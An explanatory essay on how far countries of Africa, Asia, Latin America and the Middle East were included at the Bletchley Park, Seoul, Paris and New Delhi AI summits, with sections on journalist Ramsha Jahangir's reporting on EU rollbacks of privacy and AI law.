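# Ramsha Jahangir on Global Majority inclusion at international AI summits

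## Ramsha Jahangir and the first two summits, Bletchley Park and Seoul

Ramsha Jahangir is a Pakistani journalist who writes about technology and human rights. She is Deputy Editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. At the AI summits, governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Companies and some researchers and campaigners also attend. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next three were in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The summit declarations are not binding, but people have argued from the start over who gets to write them. Much of the argument concerns the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Most people live in these regions, but outside China, hardly any leading AI developers have their headquarters there.

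### Jahangir's record

Jahangir's author page at Dawn, a Pakistani English-language daily, lists articles from September 2020 to August 2024, most of them about who controls the internet in Pakistan. She reported on a network that urged people to mass-report accounts critical of Islam and the government, and on a technology industry group's complaints about the state's rules for online platforms. In April 2022 she covered the online campaign around the fall of Prime Minister Imran Khan, and in August 2024 she reported the authorities' admission that they had updated a "web management system".

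She also led policy and communications at the Global Network Initiative (GNI), where technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics work on free expression and privacy. In 2024 she was one of seven reporting fellows at Tech Policy Press. *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025) announced in January 2025 that she was joining full time as Associate Editor and still occasionally represented GNI as a senior fellow. She is now Deputy Editor and lives between Amsterdam and Karachi, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Ramsha Jahangir*.

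There is no known article, interview or panel remark by Jahangir about Bletchley Park or Seoul. Both summits took place before she became an editor, Bletchley Park before her fellowship and Seoul midway through it.

Between the two summits, Jahangir spoke publicly about AI in *Pakistan and the Intersection of Tech & Elections* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2024), a discussion of Pakistan's February 2024 election. Imran Khan was in jail, and his party could not stand under its own name. It used software to deliver speeches in a copy of his voice, attributed the scripts to him, and labelled the recordings as synthetic. Justin Hendrix, who runs Tech Policy Press, remarked that most talk about AI and elections was about risk, and asked whether this was a counter-story. Jahangir called it "not a countering perspective, but a different perspective". Parties with little money had told her that AI helped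 them produce posters and social media posts. She approved of this as long as AI was used responsibly, and mentioned deepfakes of Khan and low digital literacy as reasons for care. Of the harms she described, she spent the longest on blocked websites and days of disruption to Twitter. She and Hendrix did not discuss the summits. Pakistan had not been among the countries at Bletchley Park.

Other writers' articles in Tech Policy Press are not evidence of what Jahangir thinks, even where she may have edited them. The site, which depends on foundations and individual donors, publishes several kinds of writing. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) is a news report by one of its fellows. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) is the transcript of a panel that Hendrix moderated. *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*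 (Sinha, 2026) is criticism by a contributing editor, published under his own name and labeled "Perspective". The site has also run a critique of the summits by GNI and co-authors.

### The term "Global Majority"

"Global Majority" and "Majority World" both mean the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who make up most of humanity. "Global South" is an older name for roughly the same countries, and many governments, including India's, prefer it.

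Writers define the Global Majority differently. Chinasa T. Okolo, who founded the research organisation Technecultura, and Mubarak Raji, a Nigerian lawyer, add the Caribbean and Oceania in their chapter *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). They also require that the countries have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and that their communities have been racialised into ethnic minority groupings. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, contrast a "Global AI Majority" with the few countries that have advanced AI capabilities.

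The objection to any of these terms is that it groups countries with little in common. A term that covers both China and Vanuatu, for example, will not predict what either wants from a summit. Okolo and Raji's own survey supplies good evidence for this objection. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 has a category for risks to African values and another for environmental harm. The guide published by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, is a practical manual with case studies and risk assessment templates. In their Santiago Declaration of October 2023, Latin American governments took a human rights approach borrowed from UNESCO. The Pacific island states had no standalone AI framework. China holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents, against 14.2% for the United States.

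Apart from China, the countries the term covers are in a similar position. According to Okolo and Raji, they mostly use AI systems that others built, trained on other people's data, under rules that others drafted. That is a reasonable basis for asking who attended the summits, as long as nobody expects these countries to agree with each other.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and gave it a narrow subject, "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain published five objectives on 4 September, two months before the summit. Four concerned the risks of frontier AI and what to do about them. The fifth was to show that safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

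UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, said to expect about 100 people. The UK government eventually counted about 150 representatives.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the text, which the UK government published with a list of participants as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse of the most capable models or loss of control over them. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

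On the second day a smaller group met. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, together with ten AI companies and laboratories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral. These governments accepted a growing role in seeing that frontier models built in their own countries go through outside tests, before and after release. Sorted by region, the two lists look like this:

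| Region | Agreed the Bletchley Declaration | Backed the safety-testing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | none |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile | none |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | none |
| Rest of Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom |
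| North America and Oceania | Australia, Canada, United States | Australia, Canada, United States |

Sixteen of the 28 Bletchley signatories are in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, or twelve if Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are excluded. Those numbers make it hard to sustain the description of the signatories as dominated by the Global North in Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). The judgment depends heavily on how the Global North is defined, since Research ICT Africa names China alongside Britain and the United States. The description fits the second day far better, when nobody from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East took part, and neither did India or China. Only three of the African Union's 55 members attended the summit at all.

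Representation was even less balanced outside government. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 organisations on the industry list, 20 of them headquartered in the US. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside many British and American institutes. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) praised the summit for bringing in governments from the Global South, but judged the region's representation beyond governments "middling at best".

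### The argument over the "safety" agenda

A critic writing for LSE contrasted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's talk of a "truly global" expert panel with the government's own description of the event as one for a small number of countries and organisations that had already done some thinking in the area. The critic concluded that representation had never been a goal, and also objected that only misuse and loss of control were up for discussion.

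I think the second complaint is the weightier of the two, and the African Union's strategy helps to show why. Okolo and Raji list the risks it covers: electronic waste, carbon emissions, data centres' demands on water, unemployment, gender inequality, unequal access to AI, misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Only misinformation overlaps with Bletchley's list of cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental risks to experience of mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, for which they hold mostly foreign companies responsible. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) cite a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries, and argue that people there have reason to doubt systems designed on the assumption that a Global North template will work everywhere.

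Some participants at Bletchley Park did raise these issues. The UK government recorded a disagreement over which risks to put first. Some participants held that AI's effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Others pointed out that developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI work in Africa. But when the chair listed eight more ambitious policies for later summits, equity came last, as a question that participants had "also discussed". Similarly, the declaration uses the word "inclusive" six times, but never in the two-point agenda that the governments set themselves, which is to identify frontier risks and build policies to address them.

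The guest list at Bletchley Park was more international than the preparation. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament described gathering views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" beforehand, and the chair named the Royal Society, techUK, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute as hosts of the preliminary discussions. Okolo and Raji's standard for inclusion is that countries should help originate an agreement, not just sign what others have drafted. By that standard, the inclusion of countries such as Kenya and Brazil at Bletchley Park went little further than attendance. Helping to draft an agreement doesn't ensure that a country joins it, though. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but none of them had signed it by July 2025.

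Civil society groups that had taken part criticised "framing a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts", in a passage quoted in Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*. They said this would further concentrate power in the industry and shut out other perspectives.

Clifford defended the short guest list on practical grounds, saying that the venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting. The results give his argument some support. The United States and China signed the same warning about catastrophic harm, and the Deccan Herald piece, though critical, acknowledges that Bletchley came closer than any later summit to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements on companies. The guest list was also fairly broad compared with those of earlier forums. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written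 before the summit, named the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as forums that had left out the Global South, and noted that some Global South countries were reportedly on Britain's list.

The other defence is that severe risks cross borders. A pathogen designed with a model's help, or an attack on banking software, would reach Lagos as easily as London. The governments called many AI risks "inherently international" in the declaration. Adan (2025) goes further in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, arguing that investment in safety helps emerging economies innovate and develop over the long term.

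I find the second defence convincing as a reason to hold a summit on frontier risk, but it is also a reason not to keep the summit small, because if everyone bears the risk, everyone has a stake in how the testing goes. The ten governments partly conceded this. They planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, provided they could do so safely, and to look at supporting testing capacity in developing countries "as appropriate". At the summit, China's vice minister Wu Zhaohui asked for more, and ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes his call to "increase the representation and voice of developing countries". Years later Kenya's envoy Philip Thigo, whose country had been at Bletchley Park, was still describing the Global South's exclusion from safety discussions as structural, according to Digital Watch's *Towards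 a Safer South*.

### Seoul, May 2024

In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), ministers said that South Korea would co-host a follow-up "mini virtual summit" within six months. Britain and South Korea hosted it on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video link on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The title, AI Seoul Summit, no longer included "safety", and the hosts had added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. Research ICT Africa calls the new framing notably broader.

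The leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, named inclusivity as a goal alongside safety and innovation, but only ten countries and the EU signed it. The same ten had backed the safety-testing statement at Bletchley Park. The ministers' statement the next day had wider support, from 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda but not China.

A guest on Interpreting India's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), who attended all four summits, remembers Seoul as the one that formally brought in the private sector. Its most specific outcome was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers signed. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below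 that level. The signatories were more varied than the companies at Bletchley Park and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, but none came from Africa, Latin America or India.

The companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments where appropriate. Governments whose citizens only use the models had no such role. The promises were also voluntary, and several participants at Bletchley Park had already said that such promises would eventually need a legal basis. Britain has not yet provided one. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience in the autumn of 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported. France, the next host, used "action" in its summit's name where Britain had used "safety".

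## The Paris AI Action Summit of 2025

There is no known article or recorded remark by Jahangir on the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. She spent much of that year reporting on the European Union's technology laws, which EU leaders promised in Paris to simplify.

### The statement and the two refusals

France hosted the summit in the Grand Palais, with India as co-chair. It ended with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, keep it open and trustworthy, and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Their priorities also covered jobs, the environment and international coordination.

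The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives attendance as "over 100 countries". *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives "over 90 other countries", a minor difference. Reports of the number of signatories vary more. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published a list of 60: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Hendrix's *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reports more than 70 nations. That figure may come from a longer list attached to the statement, which has 73 entries but includes UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the company Hugging Face, and lists Estonia twice.

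The United States and Britain refused to sign the international AI declaration. The British government complained that it provided too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated those reasons and pointed out that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris.

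This explanation did not satisfy everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with. Faisal Lalani, one of three contributors to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), speculated that Britain was probably afraid of losing American cooperation with its AI institutes. Still, Britain's stated reasons fit its role as host of the Bletchley Park summit, where severe risks had been the main subject.

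The Law Gazette reported that the American government gave no reasons. Vice President JD Vance's speech came closest to an explanation. He promised American dominance in AI, rejected an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also warned countries that cheap technology could chain them to "an authoritarian master", and he left after speaking.

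Britain wanted the declaration to say more about security, while the United States opposed much of the regulation other governments were considering. The United States has the most direct power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it did not join the signatories' promise of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

### From "safety" to "action"

According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the word "action" in the summit's name meant AI adoption. Sinha (2025) argues in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* that the Paris summit's name, structure and focus signalled a deliberate move away from safety and regulation towards innovation and the use of AI.

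The programme supports Sinha's reading. Its main themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The statement covers the earlier summits in one short paragraph that commends them and notes the voluntary commitments made there. It does not record whether the sixteen developers who promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so.

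But the new programme also included subjects from the African Union's strategy that the Bletchley Park summit had neglected. Governments discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits and welcomed an observatory to track it with the International Energy Agency. They backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs, listed gender equality and linguistic diversity among the questions for global governance, and cited the African Union's strategy by name. The subjects in the Paris statement are much closer to the concerns African governments had raised.

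It requires very little of anyone, though. In *AI Action Summit*, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, whose director attended, calls the measures vague and unenforceable. *AI Summit*, by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, describes an "uncritical embrace of AI's potential" and a worrying shift towards deregulation.

Sinha worries about what India would do with the new agenda. He describes its government as lax about AI even in healthcare and facial recognition, and expects that a focus on investment and access would help it avoid scrutiny. He is also wary of "sovereignty", the word President Emmanuel Macron used in Paris to explain why countries wanted to take part in AI. He thinks the word appeals to national pride and is vague enough to cover whatever a government finds expedient. Counting governments is therefore an imperfect measure of inclusion, because a government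 can gain influence abroad while its own citizens have little protection from the systems it buys.

He also saw opportunities for India. It could use its turn as host to draw attention to language models for languages that developers have neglected, and it could build on the support open-source AI received in Paris.

In Paris, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Investors and industry had pledged three quarters of this, so TEDIC is wrong to describe it all as public funding. Macron launched Current AI with $400 million, about one five-hundredth of the European target. The platform was for public interest projects and was also meant to narrow digital divides.

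### Representation by region

The comparison with Bletchley Park below groups the states on the Canadian list by region. It counts Armenia and Kazakhstan as Asian and Cyprus as European.

| Region | States that agreed the Bletchley Declaration | States that signed the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 7 |
| Latin America | 2 | 4 |
| Middle East | 4 | 1 |
| Rest of Asia | 7 | 10 |
| Europe | 9 | 33 |
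| North America and Oceania | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 58 |

The number of signatories from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East rose from 16 at Bletchley Park to 22 in Paris, but their share fell from 57% to 38%. This is mainly because all 27 EU members signed in Paris, compared with only six at Bletchley Park. If the EU counts as a single signatory, the share is about 70% at both summits. On either calculation, Paris was bigger but no more representative, at least by signatures. These figures also give every country equal weight, so India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people, each count the same as Monaco.

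TEDIC found the African Union's presence notable and Latin America "largely absent". The signatures only partly support this. Seven of the African Union's 55 members signed the statement, compared with four of Latin America's twenty or so countries (Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay). But Africa was better organised. The African Union Commission signed in its own right, and the statement cited the continent's common strategy. Because Latin America had no regional signatory or common strategy, Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that TEDIC quotes, wanted the region's governments, civil society and academics to agree on a common agenda.

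TEDIC also made a factual mistake that weakens its case. It names twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries as signatories, including Argentina, Colombia and Jamaica, but eight of the twelve are on neither the Canadian list nor the longer one.

The critics hardly mention the Middle East, where the number of signatories fell most sharply. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but the United Arab Emirates was the region's only signatory in Paris.

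### Representation by role

The argument that Paris was an advance depends more on what countries did there than on how many signed. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that with India as co-chair, Global South countries were "not just participants but architects" of AI's emerging order. She presented the summit as an attempt to answer criticism that their representation at Bletchley Park had been symbolic.

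*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes a preparatory working group on governance that an Indian and a French official co-chaired. The group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the nine founding members of the public interest platform. The signatories also named four follow-up events, three of them planned for Rwanda, Thailand and China.

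"Architects" is still too strong. India co-chaired at France's invitation, which Ray herself attributes largely to 25 years of strategic partnership between the two countries. Sinha confirms that India was active in the working groups, but he called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's opening address "extremely generic" and noted that even the Indian press had not covered how the country's interests were represented. Nobody has published an account of which passages of the statement India or any African government proposed, so it's hard to tell whether they helped write it or were only prominent guests.

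Ray also cites the first International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which examined the concentration of AI research in a few countries. The report found too little evidence that investment in infrastructure and AI training programmes in low- and middle-income countries works. The governments in Paris nevertheless relied heavily on building capacity in poorer countries, which may be the right policy but had little evidence behind it.

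Civil society had a weaker position than governments. Before the summit, Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, an appeal from a group of organisations, asked for "a full and permanent seat at the table" and for funding to make use of it. Amnesty International's *France AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025), also published before the opening, criticised the programme and preparations, judging civil society's part in the main agenda inadequate. It called for people harmed by AI to have a right to an explanation and a remedy. TEDIC, whose director attended, reports that few civil society organisations came from the Global Majority, and fewest from Latin America. It adds that the human rights panels were shallow and that large technology companies dominated them.

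In contrast to these complaints, the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* claims that more than 700 stakeholders took part in five working groups and that the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. TEDIC, however, relays the criticism that governments drafted the declaration without first consulting civil society or academia. Both can be true, because organisers can ask hundreds of groups about themes and then leave diplomats to write the text. The figure of 800 also combines companies with civil society organisations, so it doesn't show how many human rights groups were consulted or where they came from.

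New America's three contributors differed mainly over what should count as success. Laura Kupe saw an effort at the highest levels to include Global Majority perspectives, and cited the signatures of South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria. She was assessing a programme that included her own work, since she had helped host an official side event where a minister from Barbados gave the keynote. Nicolás Grossman did not dispute who had attended, but he was disappointed that the summit had "missed the opportunity" to address the global inequalities that AI is making worse.

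Lalani, who works at the same research centre as Grossman, agreed with parts of both views. He said the summit had "certainly made sure to include the Majority World at the table", but he wanted future summits to have more commitments initiated by Majority World countries and, eventually, proportional representation. This is close to Okolo and Raji's test of whether countries help to originate an agreement. Paris did better on that test than Bletchley Park, mostly because of the working groups and the public interest platform, though the gain went to a handful of governments, above all India.

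### Jahangir on Europe's retreat from its own rules

Countries outside Europe also live with rules they had no part in making at any summit. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has served as a model for laws elsewhere, and its AI Act was the next candidate. In Paris, von der Leyen defended the Act as a single set of rules for 450 million people, but also promised to "cut red tape". Jahangir reported on the changes to EU law that followed, but her articles on them do not discuss the summits.

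For *What's Behind Europe's Push to "Simplify" Tech Regulation?*, her first long piece on the subject, Jahangir (2025) interviewed six specialists in competition policy and digital regulation that April. By then the Commission had shelved draft AI liability rules, and thirteen member states had called for a digital rulebook "deregulated where possible". Most of the six accepted that the rules were complex and hard on small firms, but doubted that loosening them would make Europe competitive. Alexandre de Streel pointed out that Silicon Valley developed in California, one of the most regulated American states. Max von Thun blamed a market split into 27 national regimes and called simplification "a code word for deregulation". Jahangir concluded that Europe suffered from fragmented markets, a lack of strategy and too little risk capital, and that without coordination even the best rules could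 become "dead letters".

In November, Jahangir (2025) wrote about a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU privacy and AI law, in *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI*. She drew on an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb and reports by other news organisations. The draft narrowed the definition of personal data, so that many advertising identifiers and cookies would lose protection. It gave companies a broader legal basis for training AI on personal data, including some sensitive data. It also let people demand copies of their data only for "data protection purposes", which might stop workers and journalists from using such requests in disputes or investigations.

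The proposed changes to the AI Act included a one-year grace period for companies deploying high-risk systems. They would also have let providers decide for themselves that a system was not high-risk without registering it in a public EU database. Merve Hickok, president of the campaign group CAIDP, called the existing reporting requirements "the bare minimum for AI accountability and transparency". Jahangir also reported that some Commission departments had five working days to review more than 180 pages, and that the Commission had prepared no impact assessments.

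Jahangir briefly addresses the rest of the world, writing that the GDPR influenced laws "from Brazil to India and California" and that a reversal in Brussels could change how other countries approach data protection and AI. This is plausible, but she quotes nobody from Brazil or India and gives no example of a government reconsidering its law. A looser GDPR would leave Brazil's statute in force but give companies there a new argument for weakening it, and Brazilians have no vote in Brussels on whether the GDPR is loosened.

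Jahangir (2025) was blunter about the policy itself in a Bluesky post on 18 November, writing that Europe was "chanting that deregulation will spark innovation" with "still nothing to show for it".

The Commission published the package the next day and insisted that it was "simplification, not deregulation", as Lawfare reported. Some observers still saw the GDPR changes as a partial retreat from the EU's role in setting global standards. In *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?*, Jahangir (2025) introduced a podcast with two researchers by contrasting the Commission's case that the changes would make the laws workable with civil society's description of them as the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history".

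The AI part became law first. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the AI Act's duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. The December 2027 date is sixteen months later than the original, a longer delay than the grace period in the drafts Jahangir described. Legislators also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The privacy part moved more slowly. At the end of May 2026, more than 20 technology industry associations were still urging member states not to weaken the Commission's proposals, particularly those on the GDPR's definitions, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch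 from Brussels* (2026).

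## The New Delhi AI Impact Summit of 2026

Jahangir has no known article, interview or panel remark on the New Delhi summit of 16 to 20 February 2026, or on the summits as a series. The Tech Policy Press pieces about New Delhi discussed below are by other writers.

India was the first host from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as the Global Network Initiative points out in *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026). Many writers call New Delhi the first summit in the Global South or the Global Majority, which is true only if South Korea doesn't count. But India is much poorer than the earlier hosts, Britain, South Korea and France, so its summit is the best test so far of whether a Global Majority host brings Global Majority countries more influence.

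### What India meant by "impact"

The hosts used "impact" to mean getting AI into use, above all in developing countries. Bean writes in *Impact, Development, and Deployment* that the summit aimed to turn new technology into results for ordinary people, partly because the Indian government wanted to stop the digital divide from becoming an AI divide. The government gave the themes Sanskrit names: three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", working groups on subjects such as skills and trustworthy AI.

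India also wanted more countries to have the means to build and run AI, an aim it officially called "democratisation". Its IT ministry promised AI that "truly serves the many, not just the few", according to Dawn's *India hosts five-day AI summit as safety concerns grow*. According to ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, India used the idea of democratisation to present AI mainly as a means of development rather than a source of frontier risk. ISAS says India also used it to resist rules written by advanced economies, by insisting that governance should not become another name for restrictive regulation.

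In *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India’s AI Summit* (Bansal, 2026), Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian think tank, explained the choice more bluntly. She said that each host picks a theme that suits its own needs, and that India's government assumes adopting AI is the path to development, even if this entrenches large foreign companies. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, told Bansal that the government had halved the budget of its own AI programme while Indian states courted those companies for investment, and that the companies were "selling sovereignty as a service".

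The summit's main products were a declaration and a set of voluntary initiatives listed by Research ICT Africa. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes affordable access to basic AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons lets countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere, and the Trusted AI Commons collects tools and benchmarks for making systems secure. Other initiatives deal with scientific collaboration, retraining workers and energy use. Investors pledged far more than governments did. Research ICT Africa gives two figures for the investors' pledges, $250 billion and "over USD 200 billion".

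### How many came and how many signed

Rodriguez writes in *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future* that more than 600,000 people took part in the summit. On the opening day, Bansal reported 35,000 registrations from more than 100 countries. The larger figure probably includes public visitors to the exhibition, since India let anyone attend. By comparison, the British government counted about 150 representatives at Bletchley Park.

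The summit's openness had benefits. In Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, attendees described conversations in every corridor with young Indians building businesses and social projects. But some also found that technology companies, development agencies and campaigners each kept to themselves, and Priya Vora of the Digital Impact Alliance thought the excitement had "reinforced some of those silos".

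The number of endorsers depends on the date and on what the writer was counting:

- When the governments released the declaration on 21 February, Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reported 86 countries.
- Three days later Research ICT Africa gave 88 countries. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* also has 88, but describes them as countries and international organisations. Two organisations on top of 86 countries would account for the difference.
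- By mid-March the count had passed 90 in Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Late endorsements are the likeliest reason, as New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the event.
- The figure of 92 comes from Nalwoga, in *India AI Impact Summit*, written for the African digital policy group CIPESA. She uses it for the countries that attended. Since other writers put attendance above 100, she may have taken a late count of endorsers for a count of guests.

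Research ICT Africa also reports that 75% of the signatories came from the Global South and 35% from the Global North. The two figures add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, and neither can be reliably compared with the shares at Bletchley Park and in Paris.

Nalwoga's count of African endorsers is more useful. She found 11 and calls the response "lukewarm". Three African states had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and seven had signed in Paris, so the number has risen each time, but other regions' numbers grew too. African states made up 11% of the signatories at Bletchley Park, 12% in Paris and about 12% or 13% in New Delhi, although more than a quarter of the world's countries are African. Africa's share hardly changed in New Delhi, even though the host was from the Global South and promised cooperation within it.

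According to Nalwoga, Mauritius and Seychelles were the only African countries to send a head of state to the summit, and four others sent ministers. She suspects that the organisers did not consult African governments enough or that the agenda did not match their priorities. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the African Union's AI strategy, which treats unequal access to AI as a risk. Cost may have been a bigger factor. Nalwoga mentions that African governments lack the funds to attend such meetings consistently, and Bansal reported that some luxury hotels in central Delhi were charging more than $20,000 a night.

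The United States signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. China also signed, making it the first summit declaration both countries had endorsed since Bletchley Park. The text required nothing of either country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) treats the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI.

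### Participation without negotiation

Hickok and colleagues make the most detailed argument about who had influence in New Delhi. Two of the four work for GNI, Jahangir's former employer, and two for the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) at National Law University Delhi. All four acknowledge that India did more than earlier hosts. The government set up working groups and expert groups, gave accreditation to outside organisations' pre-summit events, and put civil society sessions on the main programme.

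Hickok and colleagues complain that civil society's participation had no connection to the summit's decisions. Groups could speak on panels, but they had no defined way to get a proposal into the declaration, and the organisers alone decided where they could go. The terms of inclusion, they write, "weren't negotiated; they were granted". The organisers could also withdraw access, and on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech they did not admit civil society at all, though heads of state and senior executives attended. Security could explain keeping a crowd away from heads of state, but not admitting chief executives while excluding human rights groups.

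Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the same exclusion, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. She welcomed the end of invitation-only summits but noted that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers scheduled as the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

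GNI and CCG have an interest in this argument, because they organise the kind of participation they want more of. They brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to Delhi, and more than 400 people came to their events. But the case for their main remedies doesn't depend on trusting them. The summits have no secretariat, no published method of choosing hosts and no system for checking whether governments kept earlier promises. Campaigners from the Global Majority therefore have to start again with each host, often at short notice. Hickok and colleagues propose borrowing from internet governance, where forums have years of practice in multistakeholder rule-making, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments.

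Apar Gupta, the founding director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, had reached a harsher verdict before the summit opened. In *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), he reports an analysis of the 793 public events on the programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Company heads had a roundtable and a leaders' plenary, but trade unions, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had nothing of similar rank. Words such as "innovation" and "scale" appeared throughout the agenda, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the main plenaries.

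Gupta's percentages still leave about a quarter of the programme, or roughly 200 events, to everyone else, which is a lot compared with the compact programmes of the earlier summits. His keyword search, which he calls rough, also doesn't show what people said in the sessions. Other critics add little independent evidence about the programme, because Sinha, Brookings and 9DASHLINE all draw on the Internet Freedom Foundation's analysis. Gupta's point about rank still holds, since 200 panels don't make up for having nobody in the room with the heads of government.

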